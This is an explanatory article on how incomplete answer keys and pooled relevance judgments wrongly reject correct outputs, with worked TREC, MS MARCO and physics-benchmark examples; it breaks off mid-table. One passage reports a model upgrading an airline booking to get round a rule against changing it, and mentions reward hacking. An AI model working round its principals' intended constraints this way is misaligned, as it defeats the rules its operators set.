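# When the answer key is incomplete: grading bias against new correct solutions

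## How a reference comes to judge work it has never seen

Researchers usually measure a search engine or an AI model by comparing its output with a *reference* prepared beforehand: a list of judged documents, a final answer, a worked solution, or a set of tests derived from one. Output that matches counts as correct. The comparison takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but a reference can include only what the people preparing it know or think of. A correct output they did not anticipate may be marked wrong. This is a *false rejection* (many sources write "false negative"). The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong output as correct, is a *false acceptance*. Information retrieval, the study of search systems, has dealt with a version of this problem since the 1990s under the name pooling bias. The problem now also occurs in benchmarks for coding agents and reasoning models.

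A simple example comes from PHYBench, a set of physics problems for language models. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, held together by a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball sits on top. Each ball weighs P, and the problem asks for the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which becomes the reference answer when top and bottom are multiplied by √6. PHYBench's grading program scores an answer by its edit distance from the reference expression, and it gave this answer zero. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the case from an audit in which physicists reviewed the 56 PHYBench questions where the program had rejected all five of the model's attempts. They attributed three of the 56 failures to the model, 40 to the grader, and the other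 13 to defects in the question or the reference.

### Test collections and pools

In retrieval, the reference is part of a *test collection*, along with a fixed set of documents and a set of *topics*, each stating something a person might want to find. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes one such collection, TREC-COVID, which covers search over coronavirus research. Its topic 46 has a short query ("dexamethasone coronavirus"), a question about the evidence for that drug as a treatment, and a longer narrative specifying evidence of harms as well as benefits. A system's *run* is the set of ranked lists it returns, one for each topic. The reference is the set of *relevance judgments*, or qrels, which record which documents human assessors found relevant or not relevant to each topic.

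Judging documents takes the most work in building a test collection. For the earliest collections, a person judged every document against every topic, which works only when the collection is small. The 1999 TREC-8 collection, from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*). Judging every document against every topic would have required about 26 million judgments. Assessors made 86,830, about a third of one percent of that total.

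Organisers choose which documents to judge by *pooling*. They collect runs from many systems, take the top k documents of each run for a topic, and merge them into one list without duplicates, where k is the depth of the pool. For TREC-8 they pooled 71 of the 129 submitted runs to a depth of 100. Assessors judge every document in the pool and no others. Documents outside the pool are *unjudged* and by convention count as not relevant.

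The convention is less reckless than it sounds. If the pooled runs are good, deep and different enough from one another, they will have brought up most of the relevant documents between them, and the rest cannot change much. Whether they have done so is an empirical matter. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call a collection biased when its judgments are a non-random sample of the truly relevant documents, so that it may rank some class of retrieval methods unfairly. Their worry was size. Budgets hold the pool constant while document sets grow, and documents that contain the words of the topic's title then fill the pool and squeeze out relevant documents of other kinds. A system that finds those other kinds gets no credit for them unless it helped to build the pool. *Pooling bias* is this systematic underscoring of systems that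 did not contribute, and a collection is *reusable* if it ranks such systems fairly. (The leave-out-uniques test, which rescores a pooled run as though it had never contributed, estimates the size of the bias.)

A toy example shows how missing judgments affect a score. Suppose organisers pool three runs for one topic at depth 3. Run A begins d1, d2, d3; run B begins d2, d4, d1; and run C begins d5, d2, d4. These nine results contain five different documents. Assessors judge d1, d2 and d4 relevant, and d3 and d5 not relevant. Later, a new system, N, returns d6, d2, d7, d1, d3. Nobody has judged d6 or d7, though both are relevant.

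*Precision at k* is the share of the top k documents that are relevant. N has two known relevant documents in its top five, so its precision at 5 is 0.40. *Reciprocal rank* is one divided by the rank of the first relevant document. For N that document is d2, in second place, so its reciprocal rank is 0.50. *Average precision* is the precision at the rank of each relevant document, averaged over all the relevant documents for the topic. A relevant document that the system never returned contributes zero (Stanford NLP, *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*). For N the values are 1/2 at d2, 2/4 at d1 and zero for the missing d4, which average 0.33. Averaged over topics, average precision becomes mean average precision (MAP) and reciprocal rank becomes mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Another common measure, nDCG, allows grades of relevance, discounts each document by the logarithm of its rank,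 and divides by the score of a perfect ordering.

Here are N and run B, whose list continues with d3 and d5, first with the pool's judgments and then with d6 and d7 counted as relevant:

| Measure | B, pool judgments | N, pool judgments | B, complete judgments | N, complete judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
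| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

By average precision, B looks three times as good as N until somebody reads the two missing documents, and then N leads. (B's own average precision falls because there are now five relevant documents to find and it returned three.)

B never faced N's risk in its top three places, because every document within the pool's depth is judged for a run that contributes to the pool. Collection builders rely on this. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for search across languages, took between 20 and 100 documents from each run, depending on the set of queries and the run's priority. The minimum was 20 because its main measure looks at the top 20. The guarantee covers only the runs that took part, so a later system may have unjudged documents in its top 20.

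### From a pool to an answer key

A benchmark item is structured in much the same way. The prompt corresponds to the topic, and a candidate output corresponds to the document. A *verifier*, which is a program or a model, compares the output with the reference and returns a verdict. It marks an output that doesn't match as wrong, just as an unjudged document is treated as not relevant. In coding benchmarks the reference is often a set of hidden tests written with one particular fix in mind, which can reject other fixes that work.

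The likeness is weaker in where the reference came from. TREC-COVID drew on 92 teams and 556 submissions for its 69,318 judgments, and with that many systems, one team often finds what another misses. A benchmark answer often has a single author. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, along with their solutions, from specialists. They doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the set. Few people, then, are in a position to notice a mistake in a solution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work. One working solution is enough for that, but it is a poor guide to what all the other working solutions look like.

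A retrieval collection also has a finite number of documents, so assessors with enough money could read all 525,000 in TREC-8. Once one of them has judged d6 relevant, every later system that returns d6 gets credit. Nobody can list all the programs that fix a bug, because there is no limit to them. A benchmark does have one advantage, since a verifier that handles algebra well can accept endless ways of writing one formula, whereas a judgment on d1 doesn't establish whether d6 is relevant. But retrieval keeps better records. Relevance judgments distinguish "judged not relevant" from "never judged", so a researcher can count how much of a run no assessor has looked at. Grading against an answer key gives the same zero to a failed solution and to a successful one that nobody anticipated, and doesn't record which is which.

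### What the reference missed

Correct outputs fall foul of a reference for different reasons, and the repairs differ accordingly.

The rope tension problem is a case of *the same answer in another form*. Another case is a problem about a diver in PRISM-Physics, another benchmark from the same audit. The model's four-part answer scored zero, though it differed from the reference in little more than writing bx/m for (b/m)x. The reference is fine in such cases. The verifier failed to match two equal expressions, and a better verifier removes the error.

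*A different valid solution* meets the task's requirements in a way the reference does not contain. τ2-bench tests models as customer-service agents, and in one of its tasks an airline customer wants to change a basic-economy booking, which the airline's policy forbids. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out from the policy that any customer may change cabin, so it could upgrade the booking first and then change the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure because the expected behaviour was a refusal. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the route as legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, where a model games its rules or objectives. Anthropic made the model, so it is hardly a neutral judge. The upgrade is correct if the requirement is the written policy, but perhaps not if it is the airline's unwritten intention,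 and we can't tell from the expected refusal which one applies.

Loosely worded questions produce more answers of this sort. One problem in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asks for the ground-state energy of a quantum magnet without stating which of two common spin conventions applies, and the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. After their final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their own prompts were underspecified, and they expanded the grading key to accept the conventions the models had used.

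The remaining case is *an output that is better than the reference, or that exposes an error in it*. A search system may return a more useful passage than the one a labeller picked. The reference may also be wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written academic questions, one reference answer gave −√2 for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars. But 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio cannot be negative either. The reviewer traced the mistake to the last line of arithmetic and confirmed the model's answer, 2 − √2.

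When a program generates the reference answers, one mistake in the program can make many of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a tax benchmark where this happened. The task instructions included a rule that a certain amount cannot fall below zero, but the program left it out. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

In *TheoPhysEval*, graders first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong. The contributors then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after correction Astra was right in every one of those cases, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50. The experts rechecked their solutions because a strong model's answers differed from theirs, and a reference error that no trusted output contradicts is likely to remain uncorrected.

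Sorting real cases this way takes judgment. *AutoVerifier* (2026) applies a similar division to 80 disagreements between a verifier and benchmark labels. It has categories for verifier error, multiple valid answers and likely reference fault, and adds one for ambiguous or underspecified references. In the physics audit, two reviewers gave different labels to 56 of the 196 rejected answers that both had read. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the grader and the other blamed the question or its reference. The model is not at fault under either label, but the choice of label determines whether the fix is a new verifier or a new question or reference answer.

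### What false rejections do to a score

Let a be a system's true success rate. Let f be its false rejection rate, the share of its correct outputs that the grader rejects, and g its false acceptance rate, the share of its wrong outputs that the grader accepts. The observed score s consists of the correct outputs that survive grading plus the wrong ones that slip through:

s = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

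Suppose g is zero and two systems each succeed 80% of the time. If the grader rejects 5% of the first system's correct outputs, that system scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If it rejects 20% of the second system's correct outputs, the second scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which is 12 points lower despite equal ability. The second system would have to succeed 95% of the time to match the first system's score. At any true success rate between 80% and 95%, it would be the better system but rank lower.

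None of this happens when f and g are the same for every system. The identity then becomes s = g + a(1 − f − g). Gaps between systems shrink, but their order stays the same as long as f + g is below 1. If g is zero, a uniform f lowers every score, and a perfect system scores 1 − f, which readers may easily mistake for a limit of the technology.

Leaving out g is convenient, but it is a bad choice for some graders. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a false rejection rate of 0.3% and a false acceptance rate of 8.7% for an evaluator that could see the reference while it marked code. At those rates, a system that truly succeeds 30% of the time would score 36%, which is too high. Hiding the reference raised false acceptances to 14.3% and left false rejections about the same, which is some evidence that a grader can see a reference without becoming more likely to reject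 correct work. However, both rates are measured against a script's verdicts, so they don't count the error when the script and the evaluator both reject a correct program.

How much f varies between real systems is harder to establish, but the PHYBench audit suggests that it varies a great deal. Under the original grading, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. After Ansari and colleagues replaced the grader and dropped the 13 defective questions, the scores were 89.9%, 87.6% and 90.2%, which moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last place to first. With g set to zero, the identity gives false rejection rates of very roughly 0.48, 0.55 and 0.71. The new order deserves little trust because the three models are within three points of one another on 87 questions, and because the reviewers saw only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so every question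 they removed was one of its failures. But the gap between the top and bottom models shrank from twenty points to under three, and the selection of questions has too small an effect to explain that.

In retrieval, the effect depends on the dataset. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) took six families of retrieval models and, for each in turn, marked as not relevant the documents that only that family had contributed. Ten pairs of systems switched order in the ranking on TREC-COVID, eight on FiQA and one on FinRAGBench-V. No pair did on NQ, where the families overlap more in the documents they retrieve.

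## Testing whether a set of judgments is fair to new systems

Most of the systems that a reference might treat unfairly don't exist yet when people build it, so researchers can't score them in advance. They can instead take a system that helped build the reference, delete whatever only that system contributed, and see how far its score falls. Retrieval researchers have run this check since the late 1990s. Some collections have passed, and the results for others have raised doubts, but a biased collection can also pass.

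### The leave-out-uniques test

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, applied the check to early TREC collections, and Buckley and colleagues later named it the *leave-out-uniques test*. It goes like this:

1. Score a pooled run with the full relevance judgments.
2. Find its *uniques*, the relevant documents that only this run contributed to the pool, and delete them from the judgments. They now count as not relevant, as they would if the run had never taken part.
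3. Score the run again and record the change as a percentage.
4. Restore the uniques, do the same for every other pooled run, and average the changes.

The average estimates how much a later system may lose because it had no part in the pool.

Teams usually submit several similar runs, which weakens the test because a document found by one run is often found by another from the same team. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which deletes every relevant document that only one research group contributed. In the toy pool described earlier, the runs began d1, d2, d3 (run A), d2, d4, d1 (run B) and d5, d2, d4 (run C), and assessors judged d1, d2 and d4 relevant. At least two runs returned each of those three documents, so no run has any uniques and the basic test shows no change. If one team submitted both A and B, however, the stricter test deletes d1, because nobody outside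 that team returned it. Run A's average precision, counting only its first three documents, then falls from (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 to (1/2 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

Zobel found small average changes of 2.2% for the TREC-3 collection and 0.5% for TREC-5. The stricter version later gave 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for a collection of web pages from TREC-9. Scores move by about this much when a different person judges the documents or researchers pick a different subset of topics, so the field treated such changes as noise and the collections as reusable. Some cross-language collections had larger changes, averaging 6.3% (TREC-8) and 8.0% (TREC 2001). Few teams had taken part for some of the languages.

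A small change doesn't mean that the judgments are complete. Zobel concluded that the relative performance of systems looked reliable but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. They could have missed as many as half, according to the account of his work in *Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010). Rankings can still be reliable if the missed documents affect all systems about equally. According to a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, although they clustered in certain topics. Such an even spread is the retrieval equivalent of a false rejection rate that is the same for every system.

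An average percentage also doesn't show whether any systems change rank. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes a version of the test that does. For each team, researchers delete the team's uniques, rank all the runs with both the original and the reduced judgments, and report two numbers. The first is the largest fall in rank among the team's own runs. The second is *Kendall's tau*, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Voorhees considered a 2017 TREC collection called Common Core less reusable than its builders had hoped, because it had too few judgments.

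### The AQUAINT run

The organisers of TREC 2005 expected the AQUAINT collection to do well. It combined about a million newswire articles with 50 topics on which earlier systems had performed poorly. The pool drew on 50 unusually varied runs, many involving human searchers. With so many different runs, assessors could judge each only to depth 55 instead of the usual 100, but experiments on older collections had suggested this would do little harm.

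One of the 50 runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research. The topics already had relevance judgments for an older and smaller collection, Disks 4&5. Buckley's system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the relevant documents from that collection, adjusted their weights to perform well on it, and used the weighted terms as its query on AQUAINT. Most other runs relied far more on the wording of the topic.

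The run's MAP of 0.266 was slightly above the median of the pooled runs. Yet of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool (55 for each of 50 topics), about 405 were "uniques", relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had contributed. That was a higher proportion than any earlier run in TREC's major ad hoc collections had produced. Earlier runs with many uniques had tended to be among the best of their year and to have people filtering the results by hand, whereas this run was average and was made without anyone judging AQUAINT documents.

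Without those 405 documents, the run's MAP falls from 0.266 to 0.202, so staying out of the pool would have lowered its score by almost a quarter. The next largest fall was 12%, for a University of Maryland run that had the highest MAP in the pool and used a lot of human filtering. Every other run fell by 8% or less. The average fall over all runs was only 3.2%, so a researcher who looked only at the average could easily have judged the collection fair to new systems.

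### How title words fill a pool

To explain the uniques, Buckley and colleagues measured the share of a set of documents that contains a given word from a topic's title. They averaged this share over the words in each title and then over topics, so 1.0 means every document contains every title word. They also adjusted the measure for very rare words. Among the known relevant documents, the figure was 0.588 for Disks 4&5 and 0.719 for AQUAINT, and it was higher for AQUAINT on 48 of the 50 topics.

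Both collections consist mostly of news, and the topics were the same, so there is no obvious reason for relevant articles in one to use the title words so much more often. More likely, AQUAINT also held relevant articles with fewer title words, and the pool missed them. The odd run supports this explanation. The documents it retrieved scored 0.388 on the measure, against an average of 0.600 for the other runs. Its uniques, which assessors judged relevant, scored 0.530, so relevant articles with fewer title words did exist.

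Collection size matters because search systems rank documents containing the words in the topic's title first. Suppose a small collection has 60 such documents for a topic. A pool of depth 100 includes all 60, plus 40 documents from each run that don't contain the title words. If the collection grows fourfold, about 240 documents will contain the title words, and a pool of the same depth will include fewer than half of them from each run. Relevant documents that use other words will rank below the cutoff, so assessors won't judge them.

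The real rankings are consistent with this. On Disks 4&5, both the share of title words and the chance that a document was relevant had dropped steeply before rank 55. On AQUAINT, both were still fairly high at that rank, which suggests that many relevant documents lay just below the cutoff. Topics with few relevant documents were affected as much as topics with many. A depth that is sufficient for one collection can therefore be too shallow for a larger one, and no fixed number of judgments is enough for every collection.

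An unpooled system can lose credit for relevant documents that nobody has judged, but it can't gain any. Buckley and colleagues point out that a published improvement over the old TREC results therefore stands. The bias harms methods that never show an improvement. For example, the inventors of a system that matches concepts instead of particular words may give up on it.

### TREC-8 after twenty years

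A collection that passed the test in 1999 might still be unfair to neural models, which work differently from anything in the pools of that time. Voorhees and colleagues checked this in 2022 with new runs and new judgments for TREC-8. Two of their five new runs were baselines that used BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the query words they contain, and three used transformer models. They added 52 original submissions that had never contributed to a pool, pooled all 57 runs to depth 50, and removed every document that already had a judgment. NIST's assessors judged the remaining 3,842 documents without knowing which system had returned which document. They found 158 relevant documents, with none for 18 of the 50 topics.

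The researchers then ranked all 134 runs, old and new, with the original judgments and with the expanded set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings by MAP was 0.993, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order. For rankings by precision at 10, tau was 0.999. Of the three neural runs, one rose from 52nd place to 51st, another rose from 85th to 84th, and the third stayed at 96th.

Assessors judged 4.1% of the new documents relevant, compared with 5.4% of the original 86,830, so the new documents were not much less likely to be relevant. Voorhees and colleagues stress that the vast majority of the new documents were not relevant, but that is true of any pool. The rankings held because there were so few new relevant documents to find. The 158 that assessors found add about 3% to the 4,728 already known, and no run gained more than 23, or about one for every two topics.

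Several things had kept that number low. The pool went down to rank 100 in a collection half the size of AQUAINT, and it drew on 71 runs from 41 participants. Topic writers had first searched the collection and avoided topics that seemed likely to have very many relevant documents. Above all, the pool included *manual runs*, in which people rewrote queries and read results. These contributed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents. When the researchers deleted those documents and tried to recover them from the new runs and the unpooled automatic ones, they recovered fewer than 100. The most successful neural run found 50. The manual searchers in 1999 had already been finding documents that share few words with the query, which is what neural retrieval is supposed to be good at.

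A fair objection is that the neural models were too weak to test the pool well. The researchers had trained them on other data and did not adapt them to TREC-8. Two of the three ranked below the plain BM25 baseline, and a retriever in 96th place is unlikely to expose gaps in a pool. Voorhees and colleagues acknowledge the weakness but doubt that a better model would change the result. To be scored unfairly, it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones, on enough topics to affect its average. They call this hypothetical run "magical". Their argument is plausible for TREC-8, and they claim only that it probably extends to the similar collections from TREC-6 and TREC-7.

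The experiment without manual runs also shows that Kendall's tau can stay high when many relevant documents are missing from the judgments. About a thousand were missing, over a fifth of the total, yet tau by MAP was 0.982. Automatic runs lost little because they had never returned those documents near the top, and the best manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed ahead. The neural runs did move a little, but there were only three of them among the 134 runs, too few to change the correlation much.

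### Dense retrievers on TREC-COVID

TREC-COVID also had a broad pool, but its judgments did disadvantage neural systems. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), who combined 18 retrieval datasets in the *BEIR* benchmark, measured the share of each system's top ten TREC-COVID results that had no judgment. It was 6.4% for BM25 and between 14% and 32% for three *dense retrievers*, which turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors lie nearest the query's. The researchers then judged the 980 missing query-document pairs themselves, following the original guidelines and without knowing which system had returned each document.

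| System | How it retrieves | Top-ten results unjudged | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + reranker | word matching, then a neural model reorders the results | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| docT5query | word matching on documents with added text | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| BM25 | word matching | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ColBERT | one vector per word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
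| SPARTA | learned word weights | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| ANCE | dense | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| DeepCT | learned word weights | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| DPR | dense | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| TAS-B | dense | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

ANCE started level with BM25 and ended almost seven points ahead of it. ANCE and ColBERT also overtook docT5query. The three systems built directly on BM25-style word matching gained almost nothing, because assessors had already seen nearly all of their top results.

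The share of a system's results that are unjudged is a poor guide to how much its score is understated. TAS-B had more than twice as many unjudged results as ANCE, but its score rose slightly less once they were judged. One possible reason is that TAS-B favours very short documents, which can't answer much. Its top results on this collection had a median length of ten words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Buckley and colleagues had already made the general point that many unjudged documents in a run do not prove that its score is unfair.

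The new labels are also open to doubt, because the original assessors had biomedical expertise and the people who filled the gaps were computer scientists. If the computer scientists were more generous than the experts, the systems with the most gaps would have gained the most for that reason alone. Blind judging protects against favouring a particular system, but not against applying a lower standard to all of them. Still, the computer scientists would have had to be considerably more generous to produce eight points for ANCE from 14% of its results.

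In *On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, Voorhees and Roberts (2021) reported that existing quality tests found no apparent problem with the complete TREC-COVID collection, but that no available method could definitively demonstrate its quality. Their result is compatible with that of Thakur and colleagues, who looked at nine particular systems from outside the collection. Quality tests of this kind rely on the runs available when the collection was built, and mostly measure how stable a long ranking of systems is.

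A single system can move far in the rankings even when tau is high, as an earlier stage of TREC-COVID shows. The first-round judgments came from pools only seven documents deep. *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools* (Voorhees, 2020) rescored that round's runs after assessors had judged more documents. Tau was about 0.95 on each of four measures, but one run rose 33 places by precision at 5 and only seven by MAP. Precision at 5 depends on just five documents, so it changes a lot when one of them turns out to be relevant.

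The leave-one-family-out analysis in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, from September 2026, is a stricter relative of the leave-out-uniques test, because a dense model can't benefit from the judgments of a hybrid system built on the same embeddings. The 19 pairs that changed order went with losses in nDCG@10 of up to 0.055 on TREC-COVID, 0.033 on FiQA and 0.012 on FinRAGBench-V. On NQ the largest loss was 0.008. A loss of 0.055 is smaller than what ANCE gained from the extra judgments, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2026 analysis used a language model's judgments and different retrievers. Removing one family of six also takes away much more of the pool than removing one team of 92. (Its remedy is to have a language model judge whatever each new system adds.)

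### What the test can't detect

Every version of the test uses an existing system as a stand-in for a future one, so it measures only how fairly a collection would score a new system that resembles a pooled run. In the toy pool, no run had any uniques, so the average change was zero and the collection passed. But the average precision of system N, a later system, was 0.33 when it should have been 0.80.

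Real collections can fail in this way. For TREC's terabyte collections of 2004 and 2005, organisers pooled runs over 25 million web pages. The average change when a run was left out of the pool was 9.6% in the first year, which was a warning, but 3.9% in the second, which looked acceptable. Buckley and colleagues think that both collections are biased. Participants had to submit runs that used only the topic title as a query, and most runs did. At rank 1,000, ten times the depth of the 2005 pool, an average title word still appeared in about two thirds of the documents. The pooled runs and the judgments were all biased towards documents containing title words, so leaving one run out made little difference. The evidence for bias was circumstantial, because nobody had submitted a run different enough from the others to expose it.

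AQUAINT's builders were luckier because Buckley submitted sab05ror1. Without it, the largest change would have been 12%, for a manual run of a familiar type, and they would have had little reason to investigate. A bad result on the test is good evidence of a problem, but how much a good result shows depends on how varied the pool is.

Other checks can help, but each has a weakness. Carterette and colleagues suggest measuring what proportion of each new system's top results has already been judged. This check is specific to the system, but as TAS-B shows, the unjudged results may not include anything relevant. A large share of relevant documents in the pool is another warning sign, because more probably lie outside it. The share was about 5% for TREC-8, 17% for AQUAINT and 23% for the second terabyte collection. Voorhees has used one third as a danger level for a single topic. Yet in TREC-COVID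 almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, and tests of the collection's stability still found no problem.

The most direct check is to make an unusual run on purpose and judge what it finds. Buckley and colleagues tried this on a small web collection from TREC-8 whose relevant documents contained suspiciously many title words. They built a run by the same method as sab05ror1. An assessor judged its first 15 unjudged documents for each topic and found fewer than one new relevant document per topic. The many title words were therefore not a sign of biased judgments, probably because web pages differ from news articles.

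### Running the test on a benchmark

The test carries over to a benchmark if several people or systems solved each task independently and their correct solutions together form the reference. Its builders need to record who contributed each solution, which retrieval organisers do as a matter of course. They also need *adjudication*, a fresh judgment of each solution against the task's requirements, because a solution that fails to match the others may simply be wrong. The procedure is then:

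1. Grade one solver's outputs against the full reference.
2. Remove every solution that only this solver contributed, treating solutions that the verifier considers equivalent as one.
3. Grade the same outputs again with the same verifier.
4. Repeat for each solver, and then for each group of solvers who are likely to think alike, such as people from one laboratory or models from one developer.
5. Report the largest change and any changes in rank along with the average.

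Suppose four teams attempt 100 tasks and adjudicators accept 70 of team D's solutions. The verifier can match 56 of those 70 to a solution from another team. If D's solutions are left out of the reference, its score falls from 70 to 56, a 20% loss. If the other three teams lose 2% each, the average loss is 6.5%, which is not close to any team's actual loss. A new system that works like the other three will get a nearly fair score, but one that works like D will lose about 14 points.

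Hidden tests need a different arrangement because code usually has to pass all of them, so adding another solver's tests can make the reference stricter instead of broader. The builders can write tests from every solution except D's and then run D's code against them. If adjudicators have accepted D's code but it fails, the tests require something that the task did not.

The choice of which solvers to leave out together matters more than the arithmetic. If all the solvers were human physicists, leaving one out shows how the benchmark grades another physicist, but very little about how it grades a language model. If the pool contains both, leaving out all the models at once is worth doing. With only three or four solvers, each removal also takes away a large part of the reference, so the test will tend to exaggerate the loss for newcomers who resemble the existing solvers, though it can still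 understate the loss for those who don't.

A 2014 TREC track is a close precedent in retrieval for a task without a fixed list of possible answers. Systems recommended places to visit and could return any page on the web. In *On the Reusability of Open Test Collections*, Hashemi, Clarke and colleagues tested the track's judgments, which came from 25 runs by 14 teams, pooled to depth 5. Leaving out one run at a time gave a tau of 0.62 by precision at 5. Leaving out a whole team gave 0.39, far below the 0.9 that researchers usually require to treat two rankings as equivalent. The first test was milder because eleven of the teams had submitted two runs, so when one was left out, the other still contributed to the judgments. The shallow pools and the personal preferences built into each request explain part of the result, and Hashemi and colleagues thought they mattered more than the open web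 did. Still, a benchmark with few solvers and many possible solutions looks more like this track than like TREC-8.

A key with a single author can't be tested this way, because every solution in it is unique to that author and removing them all leaves nothing to grade against. The author's score would fall to zero whether the key was excellent or terrible. MS MARCO, a large retrieval dataset in which most queries have only one labelled passage, has much the same problem.

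Voorhees had a related problem with TREC collections from 2019 and 2020, where an algorithm chose many of the documents to judge by learning from the judgments so far. Those documents belonged to no team, so uniques were undefined. The researchers could still leave a team out and rerun the whole selection process. In 5,760 such trials, tau fell below 0.92 only once. A key written by a single author has no such process to rerun, so its builders would have to find a second person to solve a sample of the tasks without seeing the key, then decide which of the answers are correct. The share of that person's correct answers that the key rejects is a first estimate of the key's false rejection rate, at least for people who work in a similar way.

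## What happens when systems do better than the labelled answer

MS MARCO, which Microsoft built from questions typed into its Bing search engine, is about as close as retrieval benchmarks come to having one reference answer per item. Its development set has 6,980 queries over 8.8 million short passages, and 94% of the queries have a single labelled passage. By 2021, researchers had noticed that their systems were returning passages that looked better than the labelled ones. This is a worse problem than labels that omit a relevant passage, because a system can lose points for ranking the best passage first.

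### Where the labels came from

According to *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022), assessors saw each query with the top ten passages from a single retrieval system. They marked one or occasionally several passages that contained an answer, and the organisers dropped the query if none did. Nobody seems to have asked the assessors to find every answer or choose the best one, as Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*.

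A few labels are wrong, as reference answers in science and mathematics benchmarks sometimes are. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) gives the example of a query about the founding of professional ice hockey, where the labelled passage gives 1997 and an unlabelled one gives the correct year, 1917. More often, the labelled passage is good but is an arbitrary choice among several good ones. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection*, Mackenzie, Petri and Moffat (2021) show BM25's results for the query "how long is super bowl game". The top three passages all give an answer of about four hours, but the labelled one is third, so the reciprocal rank is 0.33. It would have been 1 if the same three passages had been returned in reverse order.

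The MS MARCO leaderboard ranked systems by MRR over the top ten results. The best score rose from 0.167 in November 2018 to 0.439 in September 2020. The RocketQA team, whose system reached 0.439, read unlabelled passages that their retriever had ranked highly and judged 70% of them relevant.

### The label against the ranker's choice

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested the suspicion by comparing a neural ranker's top passage with the label for every development query. The ranker was over a year old and stood 30th on the leaderboard. Its top passage matched the label for 1,868 queries and differed for 5,112. For each of the 5,112, a crowd worker saw both passages side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better answered the question. This kind of choice, called a *preference judgment*, can separate two passages that an assessor would call relevant if shown one at a time. Workers preferred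 the ranker's passage 2,996 times (59%) and the label 2,116 times (41%).

One query was for the steps of a waltz. The label listed the leader's steps and referred to a diagram that the reader couldn't see, while the ranker's passage explained the whole box step in words. Another query was "what is ladder move". The label was about climbing the career ladder, and the ranker's passage was about an instruction in ladder logic, a programming language for industrial machines. The worker chose the ranker's passage, but another worker might have had careers in mind.

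A ranking that always put the labelled answer first would have a perfect MRR of 1, but people would more often prefer this mid-ranked system's top result. Arabzadeh and colleagues call the system "better than perfect" in this sense.

The workers made many mistakes. As a check, they also compared the label with the ranker's second passage for the 1,868 queries where ranker and label agreed, and they preferred the second passage 34% of the time. If the label was always better, they were wrong in about a third of cases, though the true rate is probably lower because the second passage must sometimes have been better. Random errors pull a result towards 50%, so they can't explain a majority for the ranker. If a third of the choices were random errors, the ranker's passage was better in about three quarters of the disagreements. A preference shared by the workers, such as one for longer passages,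 would be harder to rule out because it would push the errors in the same direction.

### A tournament for new labels

In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether better labels would change the leaderboard. For 500 queries, they pooled the original label with the top passage from each of about a dozen runs, most of them from the upper part of the leaderboard. Workers compared every pair in each pool once, for a total of 4,210 comparisons, and the passage with the most wins became the new label. When passages tied for first place, the researchers recounted using only the comparisons between them. For 46 queries, three passages beat one another in a circle, and all three became labels.

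| Run | Leaderboard place | MRR, old labels | MRR, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the old labels | none | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| A | 3 | 0.401 | 0.507 |
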